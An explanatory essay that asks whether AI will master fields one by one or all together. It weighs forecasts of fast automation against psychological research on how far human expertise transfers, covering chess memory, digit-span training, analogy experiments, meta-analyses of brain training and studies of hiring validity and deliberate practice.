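# Domain expertise and general intelligence in forecasts of transformative AI

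## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about how soon it could arrive, partly because they disagree about how much skill in one field helps in another, which is an old question in psychology. Psychologists who study human experts have mostly found that it helps little. People reach the top of a field by spending years in it, and a chess master is no better than anyone else at medicine. But AI companies sell single models that draft contracts, write software and work through chemistry problems. How fast AI could take over work across the economy depends partly on whether these models share the limits of human experts.

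Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transformative AI could arrive soon. He writes that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies, and that gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law have been similar. If the trend holds for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In another essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he predicts that if the trend continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most.

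In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones accepts that neural networks can probably learn anything people can do, but still expects "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". Hugh-Jones reasons that people spend years specialising and do not easily carry their skills to a new field, so we should probably expect the same of AI. Even a system that reasons and learns as well as a person might then be far from doing every job as well as a person.

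### The fast-automation argument

The argument for rapid automation across many fields has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One system can learn many fields.
2. Its skill in those fields improves with scale, meaning more computing power and more training data.
3. Copies are cheap. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many instances as its computers allow.
4. Therefore the fields fall together, within a few years of each other.

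Expertise research challenges premise 1, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a single model can hold many skills. Few people dispute that now. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. On the strong reading, learning some fields makes the next one easier to learn. A system could satisfy only the weak reading. In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) describes such a system, an "archipelago of experts" made of millions of specialised modules with no shared principles. He argues that it would count as general intelligence because human expertise is built in much the same way.

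Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the strong reading. Suppose that bringing a model up to professional standard in its first field takes one unit of money and data. If every further field takes the same amount, a hundred fields take a hundred units. If each new field takes half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays below two units however many fields the developer adds. The real amounts will follow neither pattern exactly, but forecasters who disagree about premise 1 are in effect disagreeing about where between the two patterns those amounts fall.

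The other premises depend on this one. Amodei describes scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and performance, as predicting growth in "general cognitive capabilities", which presupposes that the growth extends beyond the fields a developer trains for. Fortune (2026) reports his prediction that computing clusters will be able to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed by about 2027. Amodei also imagines a nation with 100 million such geniuses assigning ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to intelligence analysis and so on. This works only if the geniuses assigned to drones know how to make them or can soon learn. Copying a model multiplies the skills it already has, but adds a missing skill only if the copies can practise and pool what they learn.

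### Three senses of "general"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "general", which has at least three meanings in this debate: having many skills, learning new skills quickly, and having scores on different tests that rise together.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. (Yann LeCun, a co-author, disagrees with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether even human intelligence is general.) OpenAI defines AGI by what systems can already do, which is to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by learning, as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains from a given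 amount of prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of machine reasoning, quotes Chollet's definition and warns that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises. From here on, general learning ability means the capacity to acquire new skills quickly in many fields, as distinct from already having them.

A system can become highly skilled even if it learns slowly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached a very high standard at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* estimates that human professionals learned the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did, even assuming they needed a very generous 23 years of solid practice.

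That ratio is not a reliable guide to today's models. In ARC-AGI-3, a test by ARC Prize, the player must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and up to 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between turns. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures came from tests on about 500 members of the public. This is fast learning, though in small, closed games with fixed rules and an immediate response to every move. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

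Capable models do not all have the same abilities. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Meta's Muse Spark Open 89% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that developers have had since 2019 to prepare for, but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. A reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 score would badly misjudge how the model handles new problems.

The remaining sense comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, g, or general mental ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in this literature describes correlations between abilities, not simply their number. He also distinguishes g as a statistic that summarises these correlations from g as a single capacity that would cause them. The statistic is well established,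 but whether such a capacity exists is disputed.

AI models show the same kind of pattern on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them. Across 17 benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. This could mean that models have one underlying ability, and that when it grows they improve at everything, tested or not, though the correlations alone don't prove it.

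Scores in different fields can rise together even when learning in one field doesn't help in another. In an invented example, a developer buys training data for law, chemistry and programming every year, and each purchase raises one score by ten points without affecting the others. Over three releases, law goes from 40 to 50 to 60, chemistry from 50 to 60 to 70, and programming from 30 to 40 to 50. The correlation between any two fields is perfect, but nothing the model learned in one helped in another. Its skill at town planning, for which the developer bought no data, has not changed. A forecaster who took the correlation as a sign of learning ability would wrongly expect the next release to be better at town planning.

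Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world in which a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI adds that a developer with enough money can improve every skill at once by paying for each one, a possibility both camps tend to overlook. Learning field by field is therefore not necessarily slow, since AI could master many fields at around the same time even if nothing carries over between them, for as long as the money, data and computing power last.

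### Terms from the study of expertise

**Domain expertise** is reliably superior performance in one field, built on knowledge and practice specific to that field. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both keep traffic from colliding, but the median guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year and the median controller earns $137,380. According to Autor and Thompson, expertise commands a price only if it is scarce and serves a goal that people will pay for.

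**Near transfer** occurs when a skill carries over to a closely similar task, and **far transfer** occurs when it carries over to a task in a different field. Someone who can drive a small car can drive a van after a few careful minutes, which is near transfer. If learning to drive also made them better at managing a budget, that would be far transfer. The two are hard to tell apart in advance, because tasks that look alike to an outsider may require largely different skills. Kilov's examples include neurologists, who do poorly when they diagnose heart cases, and a writer of manuals for home electronics, who cannot simply switch to newspaper articles.

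**Tacit knowledge** is knowledge that skilled people use but have not put into words, or cannot. A baker can tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe that says "until elastic" is of little use to someone who has never felt elastic dough. An AI developer can interview its staff to record what they haven't written down, but not what they are unable to say. Hugh-Jones notes that text can still convey some tacit knowledge indirectly, as when people who read an internet forum for long enough develop a feel for its culture that no post describes.

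**Feedback** is information on whether an action or judgement was right. It varies in speed, clarity and cost. A person adjusting a shower tap learns within seconds whether the last turn was too much. Parents who choose a school wait years for the result and never see how their child would have done at another. Feedback is useless where there is nothing to learn. A roulette player finds out at once whether each bet was right but never improves. A **valid environment** is a field in which observable cues are reliably related to outcomes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who trust expert intuition only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had prolonged practice with feedback.

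**Deliberate practice** is structured practice aimed at specific weaknesses, with feedback. A pianist does it by repeating four difficult bars while a teacher corrects the fingering, but not by playing the whole piece through for pleasure. Without it, people can repeat an activity for decades and barely improve, as most commuters do with driving. The idea is associated with the psychologist Anders Ericsson, whom *Generativism* (2026) cites for the traditional view that expertise consists of accumulated knowledge of a field and skills made automatic by long deliberate practice. The popular rule that 10,000 hours of practice are all it takes is much less well supported. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that scientific studies dispute both the number and the exclusive focus on practice, though practice plainly matters in games, music and sport.

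### Three suspected limits, as claims that could fail

If human findings apply to AI, they should show up as differences between fields that somebody can measure.

- **Tacit knowledge.** For the same training effort, models fall further short of skilled people in fields whose practitioners write little of their know-how down. The claim fails if models trained mainly on text match practitioners in those fields as well.
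- **Feedback.** Models improve fastest where a check on their work is quick, clear and cheap, and these gains do not spread to fields where checks are slow or missing. The claim fails if training on mathematics and code improves, say, a model's business strategy by a comparable amount.
- **Practice in each field.** A model needs training data or attempts of its own in every field, so the cost of adding a field stays roughly level. The claim fails if that cost drops steeply as the model masters more fields.

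These ideas are hard to test. Epoch AI points out that outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot easily tell whether a task is new to it. A good score in an obscure field might reflect transfer, or the developer might have bought data for that field without disclosing it.

### How developers make a model, and where the limits would bite

In **pretraining**, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, which has to predict each next word or fragment of a word. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation more likely. To predict medical text well, the network has to pick up a good deal of medicine, and likewise for law or plumbing. Hugh-Jones thinks this stage has misled forecasters. In this view, models became fairly good at many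 things at once because one source, the written record, happens to cover many fields, whereas training to be a good plumber looks nothing like training to be an actuary. Tacit knowledge would be a limit at this stage, since the network cannot learn to predict what nobody recorded in any form.

**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, many of them written by specialists. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. The examples can pass on some tacit knowledge, because a specialist can often give a good answer without being able to explain why it is good. But someone has to produce examples for each field, so the practice a model needs in each field starts to cost money.

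In **reinforcement learning with checkable rewards**, the model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards it for success. Hugh-Jones gives the example of "2 + 2 =". Pretraining favours "4" as the continuation because many people have written it, while reinforcement learning rewards "4" because it is correct. A program can check a sum or test whether a piece of code works, but it cannot easily tell whether a negotiation went as well as it could have, so the feedback limit would matter most at this stage. The practice limit also applies if, as Hugh-Jones argues, this kind of training needs a lot of data specific to each task. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries, which looks like paying to train models in each field separately, though it says the training might also generalise well beyond those industries.

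Reinforcement learning offers a way around tacit knowledge, because a system can learn a skill by practising, without anyone explaining it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play three board games very well, though *Learning to Play* adds that engineers must fit the network's input and output to each game. The worst case for AI is therefore a field in which people cannot explain what they know and nobody can quickly check the result.

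Finally, a finished model can use **information supplied in the prompt**: a manual, a client's files, the record of its own attempts so far. Its weights do not change, so it loses what it has worked out when the session ends unless it or its user saves notes. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way, writing itself a shorthand for the rules as it discovered them. If models can learn an unfamiliar job the same way, from some documents and a few hours of trial and error, developers will not need to train them for each field and the practice limit largely disappears. The other limits remain, because users cannot supply knowledge they are unable to put into words, and few jobs give feedback on every move as a game does. A town planner who approves a housing estate may wait ten years to find out whether it was a mistake.

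## Experiments on how far human skill transfers

Psychologists have tested since the nineteenth century whether getting better at one task makes people better at another. They usually test people on one task, train them on a different one until they have clearly improved at it, and then repeat the first test. If scores rise by more than they would have without the training, some of the skill has carried over.

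### Judging areas and marking words

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested an assumption behind much school teaching, that practice in one subject strengthens general powers such as attention and accuracy. In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of pieces of paper of various shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, and later estimated the areas of the original pieces again.

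By the end of training, their average errors on the rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, the errors ranged from about 5 to 21. Four of the six had improved on those shapes and two had got worse. The person who was best at rectangles averaged an error of 0.4 on them and 7.9 on the other shapes, down from 10.5 before training.

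One person did improve on the other shapes, cutting their average error from 28 to 5.2. This subject had noticed a consistent bias in their guesses and learned to correct for it, which works for any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement from practice probably carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements", such as that habit of correction.

In another set of experiments, people practised marking particular kinds of word on printed pages. One subject spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time per test by 30% and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the time fell by only about 4%, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Even the 4% may not be due to the training. Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three word-marking tests twice to eight untrained people, who were 5% to 14% faster the second time.

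Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments rough and warned against reading much into any one person's record. Still, gains generally shrank quickly as the material changed, even when the task would have looked the same to an outsider.

### Chess positions and strings of digits

Chess masters, who have years of practice, can remember a position after a brief look. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

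Chase and Simon explain this with **chunks**, familiar groups of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory and recognises at a glance. Short-term memory then has to hold only a label for each group, so room for about five labels is enough to remember 20 or more pieces. The timing fits this explanation, since players put pieces down in quick bursts with longer pauses between them. When they copied a board they could see, they rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

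Textbooks later overstated the finding about random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had three players. The advantage is small, at roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, compared with about five on real positions. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the game points between them.) In a later review, Reingold and Sheridan also call the advantage very small but reliable.

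*Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found much the same across games, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for the tendency of weak results to go unpublished. Chunks can explain this too, because a scrambled board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance and a master recognizes more of them. The advantage is not far transfer, because the scrambled material still comes from the expert's own field. Gobet and Simon describe tests from 1927 in which top masters beat a control group only when the material involved chess.

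Comparisons between experts and beginners can mislead because the experts may have been unusual before they started. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, instead followed one student, known as SF, from the beginning. At first he could repeat back about seven random digits, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF learned to recall longer strings of digits. An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and made the next string one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his score jumped, because he had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for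 the mile. Groups that could not be times became ages or dates. After six months he was coding 95% of the digit sequences this way.

But SF's span for random consonants was still about seven. Months of memory practice had done nothing for his memory for letters.

Other people can learn the technique. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and to link these to a series of imagined places. They reached 80 to 90 digits. SF's case also includes some transfer, because his knowledge of running made him better at remembering digits, a task related to running only in that both involve numbers.

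### The fortress and the tumour

In the studies so far, the two tasks may have had too little in common for the skill to carry over. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used two problems with the same solution. In the main one, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays leave the tumour unharmed. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of 50 students found it without help.

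Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off, but small groups can pass safely. The general sends small groups down many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. When the experimenters said the story might contain a hint, 76% of 47 students found at least part of the answer to the tumour problem. A variant in which the general splits up the army to stage an impressive parade helped less, with 49% finding at least part of the answer.

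People rarely get such a hint outside a laboratory. In a further experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help solved it, compared with three of the 15 who were not told. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories.

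The gap between 92% and 20% arose because students without a hint failed to notice the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 points. Almost everyone who got the hint could apply the story, even though the hint did not say which story mattered or how. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

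Applying an idea can also be hard when the details are more technical. Kilov describes an experiment in which students learned to solve one arithmetic problem and then tried others that needed the same method. Only 50% to 68% succeeded, even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded.

Most studies of this kind present the solution before the problem, but there is evidence that people notice the connection more often when they try the problem first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people a useful cue after they had tried a problem and failed, and found that they used it without being told to. Gick and Holyoak had also tried this order, but it did not help. About 35% of people solved the tumour problem unprompted when they read the story midway, compared with 41% when they read it first. The order may matter for some problems and not others, and in either case many people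 missed the connection.

### What has to be shared

"Identical elements" is a vague phrase, because any two tasks have something in common. Mark Singley and John Anderson made it more exact in their 1989 book, *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, by treating a skill as a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. For example, one rule might be to press certain keys if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its start. The more rules two tasks share, the more practice on one should help with the other. Suppose one text editor requires 100 rules and another requires 80 of the same rules plus 20 new ones. Someone who knows the first editor has only a fifth of the second editor's rules left to learn. Singley and Anderson tested the idea on people learning real text editors and found that practice on one greatly helped them learn a similar one.

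This explains most of the results above. SF's rules turned digits into running times, so they did not apply to consonants. It also suggests why students missed the link between the fortress and the tumour. They had learned an action that would work, but its conditions involved armies and roads, so a question about rays did not bring it to mind.

The theory allows for broad transfer. A rule that applies in hundreds of tasks, such as how to read a table or check a sum, will help in all of them. How much expertise in one field helps a person in another depends on how many such rules the two fields share, which researchers have to find out for each pair of fields.

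### Brittle skill inside a field

If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, experts should perform worse even within their own field when those patterns no longer fit. Kilov collects a good deal of evidence for this. Skill at one surgical procedure comes from practising that procedure and does not extend even to closely related ones. When surgeons tried a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, earlier time on that simulator predicted their scores, but their years of practice and the number of such operations they had done did not. This result may partly reflect a weakness of simulators, since another study found that simulator scores are poor predictors of performance on patients.

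Kilov's example of neurologists who do poorly on heart cases is harder to interpret. It shows that a specialist's skill does not cover a neighbouring specialty. Measuring how much general medical training carries over would require comparing neurologists with people who never studied medicine, and the neurologists would surely do better.

Skill can also make it harder to adapt to a changed task, which psychologists call negative transfer. When experimenters made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, more expert players had more trouble adapting than less expert ones. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts are especially prone to negative transfer when a problem looks like one from their own field but has different causes,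 because it feels familiar. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

Chess experiments show most clearly how this happens. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe giving expert players a position with a well-known way to win, the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The position also contained a faster, less familiar mate. The players took 37 seconds on average, and all of them were sure that nothing was quicker than the smothered mate. They easily found the faster mate on a board where only it worked, and one refused to believe that it had been available before. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports eye-tracking evidence that players' first idea kept drawing their attention to the parts of the board that supported it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

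Gick and Holyoak found something similar with the tumour problem. Students who had read about the fortress proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 for those who had read nothing.

Kilov describes experts who missed a better solution that less experienced players found, but this is not evidence that expertise generally makes people rigid. In the chess experiments, a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, but the more expert the players were, the less prone they were to this effect. In a later experiment, all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

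### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory training

Practice might still improve some general capacity, such as memory or concentration, by an amount too small to show up in a study of six people. Advocates of chess lessons, music lessons and computerised brain training say that these improve general abilities. Sala and Gobet, whose work on scrambled material appears above, have combined many studies of such training in a series of meta-analyses. They measure effects in standard deviations, one of which equals 15 points on an IQ test.

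A 2016 meta-analysis found that children who took chess lessons gained 0.34 standard deviations more than other children on tests of mathematics, reading and thinking skills, which would be about five IQ points. In a 2017 meta-analysis, the same researchers found a gain of 0.16 standard deviations from music lessons. They also studied working-memory training, which consists of exercises in holding and updating information in the mind. In typically developing children, this training raised scores on similar memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations, but scores on more distant skills by only 0.12.

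These modest gains often come from comparisons with children who just carried on as usual. Children who start something new and exciting may try harder when they are retested, whether or not the activity has taught them anything useful. To address this, some studies use an active control group, in which the comparison children also start a new activity, such as draughts or sport. Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies reported smaller benefits. In 2019 they and several colleagues pooled the existing meta-analyses and, after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished results, found that the average effect on distant skills was zero.

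The case against chess lessons is the least complete of the three. None of the studies in the 2016 meta-analysis combined random assignment with both an active and an ordinary control group, so a small real benefit remains possible. The evidence on working-memory training is better. It shows that people improve at the tasks they practise and at very similar ones, which matches what happened to SF.

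### How far is far, and what schooling does

Researchers who disagree about far transfer often mean different things by the term. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci pointed this out in 2002, after a century of studies had not settled the disagreement. They proposed describing the distance between tasks along several dimensions, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, and whether people work alone or with others. Two tasks can be far apart on one dimension and close on the others.

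In the tumour experiment, students transferred an idea between two very different fields, warfare and medicine, but they met both problems on paper, in the same place and on the same day. Using a lesson from military history in a hospital ten years later is much farther transfer, and an hour-long experiment gives little idea of how often people manage it. Conversely, when an experiment finds no far transfer of one kind, other kinds may still occur.

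The best evidence for a broad effect comes from schools. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that each additional year of education raised scores on intelligence tests by about one to five points. Bright children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would prove nothing. The studies they used got around this in three ways:

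- Some compared people who had scored the same on an earlier test but then had different amounts of schooling. The gain was about one point per year.
- Others used reforms that forced children to stay at school longer, and found about two points.
- Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, and found about five. These children were usually still at school when they took the tests, so some of the gain may have faded later.

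A gain of one or two points a year on intelligence tests is small, but over several years of schooling it could add up to more than chess lessons seem to achieve. Part of the gain may be near transfer, because the tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly. Schooling may also raise general mental ability, but researchers can't distinguish between the two from a higher total score alone.

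### One task at a time

School is also unusual among the kinds of training studied because it covers many subjects over many years. Nearly all the experiments had people practice one task briefly and then tested them on another. Even SF's exceptionally long training totaled about six 40-hour weeks, all spent on digits.

Most of these experiments also measured how well people did on the new task at first, not how quickly they could learn it. Thorndike and Woodworth noted this gap in their own work, writing that practice on one task might fail to improve performance on another but still help people "to improve faster" at it. Someone who has learned to judge rectangles may be no better at circles on the first attempt but need half as many guesses to master them. Similarly, SF's span of seven consonants shows where he started with letters, but not how fast he would have improved with practice.

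This gap matters a great deal for claims about general learning ability, and there are hints that variety helps to close it. In earlier experiments, people read two stories with the same solution as the tumour problem instead of one. Comparing several examples can lead people to form a general rule, which may help them more with a new problem than any single example would. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) followed up those experiments by looking for the limits of this benefit with a handful of examples. None of the experiments in this section took adults through thousands of tasks in different fields and then measured how quickly they learned the next one.

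## Studies of working people: ability, practice and feedback

Transfer experiments measure how practice at one task affects performance at another, whereas employers want to know who will become good at a job. Psychologists have been collecting data on that second question for about a century. Together with studies of musicians, athletes and chess players, these data show how much general ability and practice each contribute to skill. They also show that years of experience produce very little skill in some occupations.

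### How psychologists extract a common factor

A common factor summarises the pattern that Spearman noticed in people's test scores. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor accounts for all the overlap between the tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings.

In an invented example, vocabulary scores correlate with arithmetic scores at 0.56 and with picture puzzle scores at 0.48, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles reproduce these figures, since each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for example). A psychologist can find the loadings by algebra, since the square of the vocabulary loading, for instance, is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, or 0.64.

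Three tests will usually fit a single factor even if more than one is involved, so a fourth test is needed to check the idea. If the fourth is a memory test with a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the real correlations are far from these, one factor is not enough. In real sets of a dozen or more tests, one factor typically explains much of the overlap but not all, so psychologists add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. A person's g score is a weighted average of their test scores, in which the tests with the highest loadings count most.

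None of this explains why the tests correlate. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed mathematically that the tests would correlate in the same way if separate abilities helped one another develop during childhood, even with no single underlying capacity.

### How well ability predicts performance at work

Psychologists call the correlation between a hiring test and later job performance the test's validity. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of hiring research that put the validity of general mental ability at 0.51. The average correlation observed in the underlying studies was 0.28, and two statistical corrections raised it to 0.51.

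One correction was for unreliable ratings. Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, but supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and random disagreement weakens any correlation. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same people would correlate at 0.60. Dividing the correlation of 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives a corrected value of 0.36.

The larger correction, from 0.36 to 0.51, was for **range restriction**. Researchers can measure job performance only in people who have the job, and those people may differ less from one another than the applicants did. If a firm hires only the applicants who score in the top half on a test, the test will appear to predict job performance less well than it really does, because the low scorers, who would tend to perform worse, are missing from the data. The standard deviation of scores among those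 hired will be only 60% of the figure for all applicants, and statisticians would raise the observed correlation by about two thirds to compensate.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept this reasoning but argue that it hardly applies to Hunter's data. Most of the workers in those studies took the test after they were hired, and in the other studies the employer never saw the scores. The employers had instead hired by other methods, such as interviews, which would have narrowed the range of test scores only to the extent that they also favoured high scorers. Hunter's correction would be right only if these methods correlated with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods were about 0.50, and at that level the correction is usually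 below 10%.

They therefore dropped the correction, averaged several large sets of studies and arrived at 0.31. Dropping the correction accounts for about three quarters of the fall from 0.51. The rest comes from adding newer and European studies and from including jobs of every level of complexity, whereas Schmidt and Hunter used only jobs of medium complexity.

Other researchers defend both the correction and the higher estimate in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Some range restriction probably affected the studies, as Sackett and colleagues concede. But if they are right about how employers hire, even a 10% correction would raise 0.31 to only about 0.34, so the true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate.

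The difference matters to employers. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, give figures for a job at which 20% of applicants would succeed. If the firm hires the 10% of applicants who score highest on a test, 37% of its new workers succeed when the test's validity is 0.30, and 52% when it is 0.50. Which estimate is correct matters less for the question of how general human ability is. On either one, a short test of reasoning, words and arithmetic predicts performance moderately well across hundreds of different jobs, which would be hard to explain if all skill were specific to one field.

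### Whether ability still matters with experience

General ability might help people only while they are learning a job. If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, as the chess studies suggest, a worker who has stored enough of them might no longer need to reason much.

Some of the best data come from hands-on job tests that the United States military gave its personnel. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed the results for 10,088 people in 31 jobs. The correlation between entrance-test scores and performance was 0.34 for people in their first year, 0.21 in the second, 0.19 in the third and 0.22 after that. In an earlier report on the same project, the group with the lowest entrance scores never reached the level at which the highest-scoring group had started. The pattern is similar in civilian records, where test scores still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among workers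 with more than ten years in their job.

These studies compared workers with different lengths of service and did not follow the same people over time. Workers who did badly may have left, which would make ability look less important among those who stayed. The data also provide little evidence about what happens after 20 years.

The evidence from games, music, surgery and flying is weaker. Hambrick and colleagues found 15 studies that could show whether expertise reduces the effect of ability. Three suggested that it does, ten did not, and two were unclear. Most were too small to be conclusive. The largest was a meta-analysis of chess, in which the correlation between reasoning ability and skill was 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones. But nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children, so age could explain the difference.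 In another study, 67 people with varying knowledge of geology mapped the bedrock of a real landscape. Spatial ability helped those who knew little geology but made no clear difference to those who knew a lot.

Knowledge of a field usually predicts performance in it better than general ability does. In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, general tests of reasoning, memory and speed correlated at 0.18 on average with the ability to choose good moves, while tests of the same abilities that used Go positions correlated at 0.46.

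### How much practice explains

In 1993, Ericsson and two colleagues made practice the leading explanation of expertise. They asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised. By the age of 20, the best violinists had practised more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, and that their theory did not require inborn talent.

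*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested this claim by combining 88 studies of more than 11,000 people. It reports results as shares of variance, the proportion of the differences in performance between people that goes along with differences in practice. This share is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The researchers later corrected these figures to 24%, 23%, 20%, 5% and 1%.

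Practice can be essential even when it explains a low share of the differences in performance. Nobody can fly an aircraft without lessons, but if all pilots had taken the same number of lessons, the lessons would explain none of the differences in their skill. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) agree that people become experts only through training and that training can improve performance enormously, but they dispute that it explains most of the differences between people. In one chess club, players who had become masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before reaching that level.

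Ericsson replied that Macnamara had counted the wrong activities. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice*, the 1993 paper, the term referred to what music students do alone between lessons. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, list four requirements:

- A qualified teacher works with the student individually and picks something the student can improve before the next lesson.
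- The student can form a clear idea of the goal, such as how a passage should sound.
- The teacher describes an exercise that gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The student can try again and again, with changes each time.

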